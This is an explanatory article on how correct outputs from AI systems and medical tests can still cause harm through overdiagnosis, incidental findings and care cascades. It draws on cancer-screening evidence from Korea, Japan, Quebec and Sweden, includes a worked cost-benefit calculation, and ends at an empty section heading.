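# Harms from acting on accurate AI outputs

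## How a correct output can lead to harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, flag messages that may signal danger and search software for security flaws. A correct finding from such a system can still leave someone worse off because of what doctors, police officers, officials or engineers do with it. People usually judge these systems by how often they are right, which doesn't account for this harm. The problem is much older than AI, and medicine has studied it longest, mostly in cancer screening. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from that work.

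For example, a woman who feels well might have an ultrasound scan of her neck. Software marks a small nodule in her thyroid gland, a biopsy confirms that it is cancer, and a surgeon removes the gland. The software's finding was correct, and so was everything the pathologist and the surgeon told her about the nodule, but the tumour would never have grown, and nobody could have known that at the time. The operation damages her parathyroid glands, which control the calcium in her blood, and a nerve that moves her vocal cords. She is left hoarse and has to take pills for life.

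The woman is invented, but her injuries are not rare. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an analysis of insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid cancer surgery, which found that 11% had underactive parathyroid glands afterwards and 2% had vocal-cord paralysis. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, studied the whole Korean population from 2006 to 2015. They counted only patients who needed care for these two complications more than a month after surgery, and each year the number was equal to between 14.1% and 20.5% of new cases. Both sets of figures include people whose cancers needed surgery.

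*Stumbling onto Cancer* (Welch, 2019) describes a real patient, Mr. Baker, whose kidney cancer never caused a symptom. He called his doctor about six weeks of hoarseness, which went away after a specialist removed a small tumour from his vocal cord. Someone had also ordered a chest X-ray, which seemed to show a widening of the space between his lungs. A CT scan found nothing wrong there but showed a 5-cm mass in his kidney. His urologist recommended removing the kidney. Mr. Baker and Welch decided against it, and about a decade later Mr. Baker died of pneumonia. The autopsy confirmed that the mass was cancer and had never spread.

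### From output to outcome

A system's output affects a person in four steps: the system produces the output, somebody interprets it, somebody responds, and an outcome follows. In Mr. Baker's case, the output showed a kidney mass that looked like cancer. The urologist interpreted it as a threat to his life and proposed surgery. Mr. Baker chose repeat scans instead, and he died of something else with both kidneys in place. The original scan would have been just as accurate if he had chosen the operation.

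Accuracy is only the first step in what researchers who evaluate medical tests call the "test-treatment pathway". According to *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, patients' outcomes depend on how well the test identifies the people whose care should change, whether their care does change, and whether the new care works. A failure at any of these points is enough to waste a good test. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out that even a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists.

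*Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* reviewed guidance from agencies that advise health systems on which tests to adopt. It found that the agencies agree that evidence of accuracy is not enough to show that a test works clinically. The most direct check is a randomized trial that compares deaths or quality of life between patients who get the new test, plus whatever treatment follows from it, and patients who get the old arrangement. Such trials are scarce, and most evaluations measure only the test's accuracy.

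Fear and habit affect the steps between a correct output and harm. Davenport (2023), in *Incidental findings and low value care*, lists likely reasons why more information about a patient's health can make things worse, and hardly any of them concern the machine. People estimate risk badly, patients and doctors are afraid, and doctors practise defensively.

### The basic terms

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a cancer that 20 of them have. The test flags 18 of the 20 (true positives) and misses two (false negatives). Sensitivity is the share of people with the cancer whom the test flags, here 90%. Of the 980 people without the cancer, the test clears 931 and wrongly flags 49 (false positives). Specificity is the share of people without the cancer whom the test clears, here 95%.

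Suppose eight of the 18 true positives are tumours like Mr. Baker's that would never have troubled anyone. Neither percentage changes, because the test is judged on whether it detects cancer, and all 18 patients have it. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) criticises diagnostic research in general for usually measuring how well a test separates disease from no disease, rather than how well it finds the stages of disease that matter to a patient.

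Those eight people were overdiagnosed, meaning that each had a correctly detected condition that would never have harmed them if it had gone unnoticed. Whether a cancer is overdiagnosed depends on the person as well as the tumour. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015) explain in *Screening and overdiagnosis* that a screen-detected cancer counts as overdiagnosed if the patient dies of something else before the cancer would have shown itself. The same slow-growing tumour might be overdiagnosed in a man of 85 but worth finding in a man of 50.

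Overdiagnosis is unusually hard to deal with because treatment cannot help overdiagnosed patients and nobody can identify them. Treatment has no harm to prevent, so it "can only be harmful", as Brodersen (2017) writes in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*. Brodersen notes that doctors can tell whether a patient was overdiagnosed only at the end of the patient's life, which for Mr. Baker meant an autopsy. Harmless and dangerous cancers look alike at diagnosis, according to Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025) in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, so doctors manage them the same way, and a patient who has had an unnecessary operation will reasonably believe that it saved her life.

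Researchers still disagree about the definition of overdiagnosis. Piessens and colleagues report that some authors reserve the word for conditions that would never have caused symptoms, while others apply it to any diagnosis that turns out to be useless or does more harm than good. Carter (2017) argues in *Overdiagnosis* that the number of diagnoses cannot establish overdiagnosis without data on the benefits and harms of diagnosis. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about AI because it separates a fact about the condition from a judgement about the response. However, it excludes some harm from correct outputs. If a patient has a tumour that would have killed him in ten years, and the surgery to remove it kills him this year, the correct finding has left him worse off even though he was not overdiagnosed.

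An incidental finding is an unexpected abnormality that someone discovers while looking for something else. Such findings are common. I.M. Matters (2015), a magazine for internal medicine specialists, cites a study in which almost 40% of people scanned as research volunteers had at least one. An incidental finding that looks like a tumour is called an incidentaloma. A cascade is a chain of tests, treatments or official actions that starts from one finding, with each step prompting the next. Mr. Baker's sore voice led to a decade of kidney scans through such a cascade.

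Lead time, the amount by which screening moves a diagnosis earlier, can make a useless diagnosis look valuable. A man whose cancer will kill him at 70 regardless of treatment survives three years after diagnosis if symptoms bring him to a doctor at 67. If a scan finds the cancer at 62, he survives eight years and counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates further, since everyone with a harmless cancer survives it. Mr. Baker's urologist supported her advice by citing a rise in five-year survival for kidney cancer from 34% in 1950 to 62%. The death rate from kidney cancer had not fallen to match, and Welch attributes the apparent progress to lead time and overdiagnosis.

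### False alarms, missed cases and misuse

People often confuse harm from a correct output with harm from a false positive, partly because the same operation can cause either. According to *The Harms of Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment in Patients with Small Renal Masses*, between 15% and 30% of the kidney specimens that surgeons remove turn out to be benign, which means the suspicion of cancer was wrong. Many other patients are correctly suspected of having cancer, but the cancer is small and indolent. Patients in both groups may lose a kidney without benefit. A more accurate detector would spare those in the first group, but it would not help those in the second and might well add to their number.

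The opposite failure is a missed case, where a test does not show a tumour that is there or nobody passes on a warning. Omission harm is harm from not getting a finding, warning or action that someone needed. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* observes that doctors and researchers mainly understand diagnostic error as underdiagnosis, and that patients worry about a missed diagnosis but know much less about the risk of overdiagnosis.

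Misuse can also cause harm through correct outputs, but the harm is intended, as when a government uses accurate face recognition to hunt down its critics. The surgeon in the opening case was already trying to help, so better intentions would not have prevented her patient from losing their voice.

### Right about one claim, acted on as another

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, in detail, about beating a man twenty years ago, and a safety filter correctly flags the conversation as describing violence. A reviewer passes the flag to the police, who take it to mean that the user is about to attack someone, and officers arrive at the user's door with weapons drawn.

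Whether the system made an error depends on its label, even though the user, the conversation and the police visit are the same in either case. If the label was "describes violence", the output was correct and the mistake came at the second link, when people took the label to mean something else. If the label was "likely attacker", the output was a false positive.

Radiologists also disagree about what counts as a false positive. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an abnormality on a mammogram that proves benign. A defender of screening, in remarks published by openparliament.ca, calls that use incorrect and "pejorative" because the abnormality was real and needed another look. The two sides are judging the scan against different claims, since it was correct as a finding of an abnormality but incorrect as a finding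 of cancer.

Acting on an accurate finding can be fatal. Skeptic's *Incidentalomas* describes the death of the writer's father-in-law, who had no symptoms when a routine X-ray showed a spot on his lung. He smoked, and his brother had died of lung cancer. Surgeons opened his chest to remove the spot, complications led to further operations, and he died within two weeks. The X-ray had correctly shown a spot, whether or not it was cancer.

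The distinction is even less clear when the output is a probability. On the standard scale radiologists use for breast findings, grade 4A means a chance of cancer above 2% and up to 10%. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital where about 8.8% of the biopsied lesions in this grade were malignant. That rate fell within the stated range, so the grade was well calibrated. As a statement of probability, it was correct for nearly everyone, including the nine women in ten whose biopsies found no cancer. A woman who hears "suspicious" and thinks "cancer" has mistaken a small chance of cancer for a diagnosis, the same kind of substitution the police made.

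There is an obvious way to abuse this distinction. A company can shrink its system's claim until the system can hardly be wrong: a filter that reports only "unusual text" will have a superb record. The fairer course is to score an output twice, against what it stated and against the claim that people predictably act on. If the only thing anyone ever does with a flag is to send it to the police, then in practice the flag is a claim about danger, whatever the label reads. (Predictions bring a complication of their own, since acting on one can help to bring about the outcome it forecast and so make it look accurate.)

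### When one more correct finding does harm

A short calculation shows how a detector can improve, make no mistakes and still leave people worse off. Assume that every finding is true. What remains uncertain is whether a finding matters, in the sense that something bad will follow if nobody acts. Call the probability of that *q*. When the finding matters, acting brings a benefit *B*. Acting costs *H* in every case, because surgery does its damage whether or not the tumour was dangerous. The expected value of acting is then

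*q*(*B* − *H*) + (1 − *q*)(−*H*) = *qB* − *H*

so acting pays only when *qB* exceeds *H*, or in other words when *q* is greater than *H*/*B*.

This closely resembles the threshold model that Pauker and Kassirer devised for doctors deciding whether to treat. As *The threshold model revisited* describes it, the doctor compares the expected utility of treating with that of not treating, given the probability *p* that the patient has the disease. The two are equal when *p* is at a threshold that *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit, after subtracting the harm of treatment. If the gross benefit is 10 and the harm is 1, the net benefit is 9 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, the same answer that *H*/*B* gives when *B* is the gross benefit.

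Replacing *p* with *q* makes a large difference. A perfect test raises *p* to 1 for everyone it flags, so a doctor who asks only whether the disease is present will treat them all. Accuracy does not raise *q*, and may even go with a lower *q*, because a more sensitive test tends to detect smaller abnormalities at earlier stages.

Now let *B* = 10 and *H* = 1, and suppose an existing detector makes 50 correct findings with *q* = 0.4. Each is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, for a total of +150. A better detector makes the same 50 findings plus 50 marginal ones with *q* = 0.05. Each marginal finding is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5.

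| | Findings | *q* | Value of acting on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both detectors | 50 | 0.4 | +3 | +150 |
| Found only by the better detector | 50 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −25 |
| All findings of the better detector | 100 | 0.225 on average | +1.25 on average | +125 |

All 100 findings are correct, and the better detector is more sensitive, catching 22.5 of the cases that matter on average, up from 20. But the upgrade reduced the total net benefit from 150 to 125. The 2.5 extra cases added a benefit of 25, while acting on all 50 additional findings to reach them caused a harm of 50. An evaluator who looks only at the bottom row would miss this decline, because the programme still does a lot of good overall.

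The numbers are made up, and the real quantities are hard to estimate. Nobody knows *q* for an individual patient, and at best we know it for a group. *H* covers more than surgical risk, since Brodersen's list of the consequences of overdiagnosis also includes psychological harm, financial strain and lost work. How to weigh *B* against *H* is partly a matter of values. Bulliard and Chiolero imagine a breast screening programme that overdiagnoses three women for each life it saves, and say that some people would find this well worth it and others would not. Counting only those four women, *q* is 0.25, and the programme is worthwhile if saving a life is worth more than four times the harm of a course of treatment. Most people would probably say that it is. This calculation leaves out that the harm falls on three women while the benefit goes to a fourth.

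The calculation also assumes that people act on everything they find. If they left the marginal findings alone, the total would stay at 150. If they could respond more gently, with a harm of 0.3 instead of 1, the same 50 findings would add 10. Whether they can is disputed. Bulliard and Chiolero think that once an abnormality is found, it is "virtually impossible and often unethical" not to investigate and treat it. Piessens and colleagues add that watchful monitoring causes anxiety, carries physical risk, and often ends in treatment anyway.

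People hold four views about where the fault lies. The first is that the harm starts with detection, so people should stop looking for things with a low *q*, because they rarely leave a finding alone once they know about it. The second is that a true finding harms nobody until someone acts on it, so hospitals, police forces and other institutions should change how they respond. The third is that AI systems should be judged by whether people's decisions turn out better when they use them, rather than by the systems' predictions. Sceptics of all three views accept that correct outputs can do harm but think that false alarms, missed cases and withheld warnings do far more.

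## The case for restraining detection

Many doctors who study overdiagnosis think the harm starts with detection. People have many abnormalities that will never hurt them, and a more sensitive test finds more of these. Doctors cannot tell at diagnosis which abnormalities are harmless, so they treat nearly all of them. If these doctors are right, the only sure way to spare someone a useless operation is not to find the abnormality that would prompt it.

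The argument goes back at least to *Advances in Diagnostic Imaging and Overestimations of Disease Prevalence* (1993), by Black, a radiologist, and Welch, the doctor who helped Mr. Baker decide against surgery. According to Durgin's *Are We Hunting Too Hard?*, they warned that better imaging can distort doctors' sense of how common a disease is and make treatments look more effective than they are.

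Suppose doctors in a town diagnose 100 people a year with a certain cancer, and 50 of them die of it within ten years. The hospital buys a better scanner, which finds the same 100 cancers and another 100 that would never have caused trouble. The disease now looks twice as common, and ten-year survival has risen from 50% to 75%, although the same 50 people die. If the hospital also changed its treatment that year, people would probably credit the new treatment for the apparent improvement.

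*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) describes how overdiagnosis reinforces itself. The more harmless cancers screening finds, the more people know someone who seems to owe their life to it, and the more popular screening becomes.

### The disease reservoir

Pathologists often find undiagnosed cancers in people who died of other causes. Welch and Black call this stock of undetected cancer the disease reservoir. In one Finnish study, pathologists examined slices of thyroid taken every 2.5 mm from 101 bodies and found papillary cancer, the type with the best prognosis, in 36% of the bodies. Many of the tumours were narrower than a slice, so the pathologists reasoned that they had missed some and would find cancer in nearly everyone if the slices were thin enough.

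Welch and Black compared the reservoir for three cancers with the lifetime risk of dying of the disease or having it spread to distant organs. The last column gives the share of patients who would be overdiagnosed if a test found every cancer in the reservoir.

| Group | Have the cancer | Lifetime risk of death or distant spread | Overdiagnosed if a test found everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, men over 60 | 30–70% | 4% | 87–94% |
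| Thyroid, adults aged 50–70 | 36–100% | 0.1% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Breast, women aged 40–70 | 7–39% | 4% | 43–90% |

These figures are crude, and the ranges are wide partly because some pathologists searched more thoroughly than others. In the breast studies, some examined fewer than ten slices per breast and others more than 200. *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower figure for the thyroid, about 10% of people, which is still 100 times the lifetime risk in the table.

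A more sensitive test also finds tumours when they are smaller, which gives the patient more time to die of something else first, so even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed. Some tumours grow slowly or shrink. Among 53 kidney tumours that radiologists measured at least twice before surgery, 21 took more than two years to double in volume and seven got smaller.

If software picks up fainter abnormalities than a radiologist does, the extra findings would come from the same reservoir. For these findings, *q* from the earlier calculation is likely to be low, although trials of AI in mammography are needed to show how low.

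### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 1999 the South Korean government started a national cancer screening programme. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) found that the rate of diagnosis had risen 15-fold since 1993, while the death rate had stayed the same. Almost all the patients had treatment, and about two-thirds had radical surgery that left them needing thyroid hormone for life.

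A real epidemic should have raised the death rate. If there was no epidemic and screening was saving lives, the death rate should have fallen. In an interview for The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, Welch said that the death rate would not "stay perfectly flat". An epidemic and better treatment could in principle have cancelled out, but only if their effects matched year after year.

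*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, a study of the medical records of 5,796 patients, found that tumours under 2 cm made up 94.4% of the increase in thyroid cancer cases between 1999 and 2008, according to MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*. Screening had found most of these small tumours. However, the American Thyroid Association's *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public* notes that cancers found without screening also rose, by 18.7%, so part of the increase may have been real.

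Richer Koreans had more scans, so comparing income groups provides another check. Kang and colleagues found that in 2012 doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in 148 of every 100,000 people in the richest fifth of the population and 85 in the poorest fifth. Yet the poorest fifth had the highest death rate from the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors rarely overdiagnose, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths.

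In 2014 some Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening, and the media reported their criticism. *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn and Welch, 2015) reported a significant fall in operations. Kang and colleagues found that new cases fell from 42,818 in 2013 to 25,165 in 2015. The number of patients who needed care for damaged parathyroid glands or vocal cords more than a month after surgery fell from 7,694 to 4,294. Thyroid cancer killed 379 people in 2013 and 331 in 2015.

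Publicity was probably not the only cause of the decline. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* dates its start to 2012–2013, before the public debate, and in 2010 the Korean Thyroid Association had already advised doctors to limit needle biopsies. New cases later rose again, reaching 35,440 in 2023 according to *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, though an ageing population may account for some of the increase.

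### Neuroblastoma in Japan, Quebec and Germany

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of nerve tissue that mostly affects young children. The tumours usually release chemicals that show up in urine, so testing for the cancer is cheap. Early detection looked promising because doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months (Woods, 2021, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*).

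Kyoto began testing six-month-old babies for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in 1973, and Japan extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s. About 90% of families took part. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) cites a report that survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. But some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment, and detecting those raises the survival rate without preventing any deaths.

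Japanese doctors had reason to suspect that screening was finding tumours that did not need treatment. According to Welch and Black, diagnoses among children under one rose almost fivefold after national screening began. Some cancer specialists offered the parents of 17 babies with small tumours the option of waiting instead of treating. Eleven couples accepted, and all 11 tumours shrank.

Researchers in Quebec then offered screening to all 476,603 children born in the province over five years. According to *Should We Screen Newborns for Neuroblastoma?* (1997), 91% of families took part at three weeks and 76% at six months. The researchers compared the results with records of unscreened children elsewhere in North America. Screening found about twice as many cancers as expected, but the death rate over the next nine years was essentially the same, according to Science News' *No benefit from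 screening*. A German study that screened almost 1.5 million one-year-olds also found about twice the expected number of cancers and no change in deaths.

Neuroblastoma screening failed because the urine tests mostly found tumours that would have gone away on their own and missed many of those that went on to kill children. About half of neuroblastomas appear after 18 months and spread, according to *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*.

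The Japanese government halted the programme in 2003 because of possible overdiagnosis and a lack of evidence that it prevented deaths, although Japanese studies had disagreed about whether it worked. The United States and Canada had never adopted it. HealthDay (2005) reports a Canadian study's estimate that not adopting it spared more than 9,200 children unnecessary treatment and more than 5,000 a false positive. By that estimate, unnecessary treatment after correct findings would have harmed more children than false positives.

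The neuroblastoma evidence is stronger than the Korean evidence, though neither comes from a randomized trial. The Quebec researchers planned in advance to compare screened children with unscreened children from the same period, whereas the Korean researchers interpreted trends after they had occurred.

### Estimating overdiagnosis

Nobody can identify which patients in a screening programme were overdiagnosed, so researchers have to infer how many there are. The best evidence comes from randomized trials with long follow-up. In Malmö, Sweden, researchers compared women who were offered mammograms with a control group. After ten years the screened group had 741 breast cancers and the control group had 591. Some gap was inevitable because screening finds cancers early. If all the extra cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, the control group should have caught up. Over the next 15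 years the gap narrowed only from 150 to 115, so those 115 cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

Even with a result this clear, the percentage depends on which cancers it is measured against and how long the researchers keep counting. The 115 extra cancers are 16% of all the cancers in the screened group, but 24% of the roughly 477 that screening found. The second figure is more relevant to a woman whose mammogram has found a cancer. If the researchers had stopped counting at ten years, they would have reported 150 extra cancers, or 31% of those that screening found.

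The same method gives a higher figure for lung cancer. In a Mayo Clinic trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests, the screened group still had 46 more cancers than the control group after long follow-up, about half of the 90 that screening had found.

Most cancers have no such trial, so researchers compare trends in diagnoses and deaths, as Ahn, Kim and Welch did for Korea. This method works less well when screening saves some patients and overdiagnoses others. US deaths from prostate cancer have fallen 37% from their 1950–1970 level, and *Reconsidering Prostate Cancer Mortality* (2020) calls screening with the PSA blood test the simplest explanation. Yet Welch and Black estimate that about 60% of the prostate cancers found by PSA tests in a large European trial were overdiagnosed, though they warn that longer follow-up might lower the figure.

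Another method is to see which cancers become more common when people see doctors more often. *Diagnostic Scrutiny and Patterns of Elevated Cancer Risk* (Chen, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) pooled 108 studies. People with neurological or psychiatric conditions, for example, had raised rates only of cancers that doctors tend to overdiagnose. This pattern suggests that doctors found more cancers because they examined these people more closely, but Chen and colleagues say it does not prove this or rule out a real increase in risk.

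Researchers can also simulate what would have happened without a diagnosis. Francis and colleagues modelled papillary thyroid cancer in the United States and estimated that between 72% and 94% of cases from 1991 to 2019 were overdiagnosed. The lower figure assumes that every untreated tumour would have spread to distant organs at once, and the higher one assumes that they would have grown at their natural pace. The model also allows for a real rise in the disease, which matters because *Trends and disparities in thyroid cancer related mortality from 1999 to 2023* reports that US deaths from it have increased.

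However, Francis and colleagues count anyone who would not have died of the cancer as overdiagnosed. That includes people whose tumours would have grown until they caused pain or trouble swallowing. Under the narrower definition used here, the true share must be lower, though the model cannot show by how much.

Breast screening is the most disputed case, with estimates of overdiagnosis ranging from a few per cent of cancers to about half. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* cites research that puts the figure at one in three screen-detected cancers. Follow-up and the choice of denominator account for part of the spread, as the Malmö numbers show. Researchers also adjust for lead time in different ways, and only some count ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts).

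One of the lowest estimates of breast cancer overdiagnosis comes from Oleg Blyuss and colleagues, who studied the UK's national screening programme. Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* that they compared 57,493 women who had breast cancer with 105,653 controls to see how attending screening affected the chance of a diagnosis. They estimated that 9.5% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed. The estimate fell to 3.7% after they adjusted for differences between women who accept screening and those who decline it.

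The result depends heavily on that adjustment, but even the unadjusted figure is well below most of the others. It also describes a real national programme, which makes it a better guide for a British woman than a projection from autopsies. The UK invites women only every three years, from age 50 to 70, so it may not apply to countries that screen more intensively.

The two sides' estimates are closer in absolute numbers than their percentages suggest. Blyuss and colleagues' estimates amount to about three overdiagnosed women per 1,000 who attend every screen, or seven without the adjustment. Welch and Black estimate that giving 1,000 women a mammogram every year for ten years from age 50 will prevent one death from breast cancer and overdiagnose two to ten women.

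By the earlier calculation, screening at those rates is worthwhile if saving a life outweighs the harm of three to 11 courses of treatment. Many women would accept even a ratio of 11 to one. The case for restraint is much stronger for thyroid cancer, where screening has led to many operations but no clear fall in deaths.

### The risk of missing dangerous disease

Some small tumours kill, and doctors who stop looking will miss them. The most worrying evidence comes from Korea. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients. There were 0.76 thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013, and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018, after screening had fallen. Kim and colleagues suggest that doctors may now be overlooking high-risk patients.

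Jung, Park and Kang (2025), in *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies*, reply that the mix of diagnosed patients changed. When doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so a larger share of them die, which is the reverse of the illusion Black and Welch described.

That explanation is correct but probably doesn't account for the whole rise. By Jung and colleagues' figures, the rate of diagnosis fell by 36% between 2013 and 2018. If all the missing cases were harmless, the death rate among patients would have risen from 0.76 to only about 1.2. They add that deaths are most frequent in the first year after diagnosis, which makes recent patients look worse because researchers have followed them for less time. They do not calculate how much of the gap this explains.

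The death rate in the whole population avoids both problems, and it fell from 1.08 per 100,000 in 2013 to 0.80 in 2018. If doctors were missing dangerous tumours, they should also have found more cancers that had already spread to distant organs. Instead, *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* found that these cancers declined from 2010 to 2016. So far the evidence favours restraint, but thyroid cancer usually grows slowly, so some deaths from missed cases may not have happened yet.

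Welch and Black would keep early detection but suggest testing higher thresholds, so that doctors would ignore small abnormalities or act only on those that grow. The American College of Radiology already advises no further tests for most thyroid nodules found by chance that are under 1.5 cm, or under 1 cm in patients younger than 35. A threshold will sometimes be wrong, since a few small thyroid cancers grow very quickly. Kim and colleagues hope that molecular markers or AI could identify those. If AI could do this reliably, it would remove much of the reason for restraint, which depends on doctors being unable to tell dangerous tumours from harmless ones.

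Doctors can also choose more carefully whom to test. When Japanese researchers screened people's lungs with CT, they found 11.5 cancers per 1,000 smokers and 10.5 per 1,000 people who had never smoked. Smokers are at least 15 times as likely to die of lung cancer, so many of the cancers in non-smokers were probably harmless. A programme limited to smokers would find fewer cancers, but a larger share of them would be dangerous.

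Patients could also decide for themselves. Welch and Black think that people in the same situation can reasonably make different choices about screening, provided they know the likely benefits and harms. Many patients currently lack this information. Piessens and colleagues cite a study in which women asked German gynaecologists about the possible harms of a mammogram, and none of the doctors mentioned overdiagnosis.

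Informed choice does little for people with incidental findings, because they never chose to look for the disease. Someone who has a neck scan to check their arteries has not agreed to thyroid screening. Once diagnosed, they may not want to delay treatment. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a few hospitals offered patients with small thyroid tumours regular scans instead of surgery, but that few patients had signed up. Welch told The ASCO Post that he understood why, since "the horse is out of the barn" once a doctor says that someone has cancer.

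## The case for reforming the response

Mr. Baker kept his kidney after his doctors found cancer in it. Some doctors conclude from cases like his that the damage comes from how doctors respond to a finding rather than from the finding itself. They welcome a better detector because some of the extra disease it finds will matter, and they want hospitals to learn to leave the rest alone.

A good theoretical argument supports this view. In the earlier calculation, acting on a marginal finding was worth −0.5, and ignoring it would have been worth 0. A doctor who knew *q* and always chose the better option would never lose from an extra finding and would sometimes gain. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, more generally, a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding.

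In practice, a finding can do some harm even if nobody treats it. A patient who learns of a lump may worry about it for years, and *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) points out that the finding may also affect their insurance premiums. The larger problem is that doctors often don't choose the better option. Reformers accept this, but think hospitals can change it.

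### How one finding leads to another

Rang (1972) gave the problem an early name in *The Ulysses syndrome*, after the hero who took ten years to get home from the Trojan War. Patients with the syndrome are healthy people who go through a long series of tests because of one odd result and end up where they started.

The term "cascade" comes from *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (Mold and Stein, 1986). Doctors already used the word for blood clotting, in which each protein activates the next. A cascade of care can start with an unnecessary test, an unexpected result or anxiety, and each step seems reasonable given the one before. The patient may not return to good health, because some of the steps can cause injuries.

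Experts can be harmed in this way too. *Incidentalomas: managing risks* (Chojniak, 2015) describes how William Casarella, a radiologist, had a CT scan of his bowel as part of a routine check-up. His bowel was fine, but the scan showed other things, which led to more tests, a needle biopsy and surgery inside his chest. He spent days in hospital and took weeks to recover.

Adrenal lumps are a good example of how this happens, because they are common and almost always harmless. Suppose a 60-year-old man has a CT scan for a suspected kidney stone. There is no stone and his pain goes away, but the scan shows a 2-cm lump on one of his adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys and make hormones.

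The radiologist mentions the lump in the report, partly for fear of being sued. Leaving it out would almost certainly do the man no harm, but if the lump turned out to be a rare cancer, the radiologist would have trouble defending the decision. Davenport says it's unreasonable to expect courts to understand that finding a cancer early can leave a patient worse off, since doctors themselves struggle to understand this.

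The man's family doctor then looks up what to do. An American guideline from 2009 recommends checking everyone with such a lump for cancer and excess hormones. If the lump doesn't need surgery, the guideline recommends another scan after three to six months and then yearly scans for one or two years. The doctor can follow this default without asking whether this patient needs it.

Suppose one of the hormone tests comes back slightly high. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, about 12% of people with these lumps have a mild excess of the hormone cortisol without obvious symptoms, while less than 1% have Cushing's syndrome, the serious disease that a large excess causes. Nobody can be sure that the man's result will never matter. His doctor is uncomfortable with that uncertainty, so she repeats the test and refers him to a specialist.

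Each follow-up scan may turn up something new, which could start a second cascade. Davenport reports that more than half of CT and MRI examinations show a mass in the kidney, most of them harmless, and that between 5% and 25% of people over 40 have a certain type of pancreatic cyst.

Eventually a surgeon may offer to remove the gland. Where insurers pay for each procedure, the surgeon and the hospital earn more by operating than by sending the man home. After a year of worrying, the man may also want the operation.

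A different rule would have prevented much of this, even with the same lump and the same original scan. A 2016 European guideline recommends one scan without contrast dye to check whether the lump is uniform and rich in fat, which would mean it is benign. If so, and the lump is smaller than 4 cm, the guideline suggests no further imaging.

Doctors' responses also vary a lot under the same guidelines. Chojniak notes that radiologists in the same institution differ widely in how often they recommend more scans, and that more experienced ones tend to recommend fewer. If the findings alone determined the response, recommendations would vary much less.

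### How common incidental findings are

An umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) by O'Sullivan and colleagues covered 240 studies and 627,073 patients. Incidental findings turned up in 45% of chest CT scans, 38% of CT scans of the colon, 34% of heart MRI scans and 22% of MRI scans of the brain or spine. They turned up in only 2% of whole-body PET scans, which show where tissue is unusually active.

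The chance that a finding was cancer depended mostly on the organ.

| Organ | Share of incidental findings that were malignant (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Breast | 42% (31–54%) |
| Ovary | 28% (11–48%) |
| Thyroid | 28% (20–37%) |
| Kidney | about 25% |
| Colon | 17% (12–21%) |
| Prostate | 11% (1–28%) |
| Parotid (a salivary gland) | 5% (2–10%) |
| Adrenal gland | near 0% (0–0.5%) |
| Brain | near 0% |

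Most of these figures are rough. Radiologists disagree about what counts as an incidental finding, and only the adrenal estimate met the researchers' standards for both consistency and amount of data. The figures for the colon, prostate and parotid gland include people with a history of cancer, whose lumps are more likely to be malignant.

The table is also weaker evidence about *q* than it seems, because overdiagnosis is common in the breast and thyroid, both near the top. Even so, the differences between organs are large enough to justify different responses. A doctor who investigates a breast lump urgently and leaves most adrenal lumps alone will do better than one who treats them alike.

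In one of the reviews, doctors needed to investigate 917 incidental findings on chest CT scans, and 19 were definitely malignant, which is about 48 investigations for each cancer. The umbrella review has no data on what those investigations involved or whether they helped patients.

### What happens after the finding

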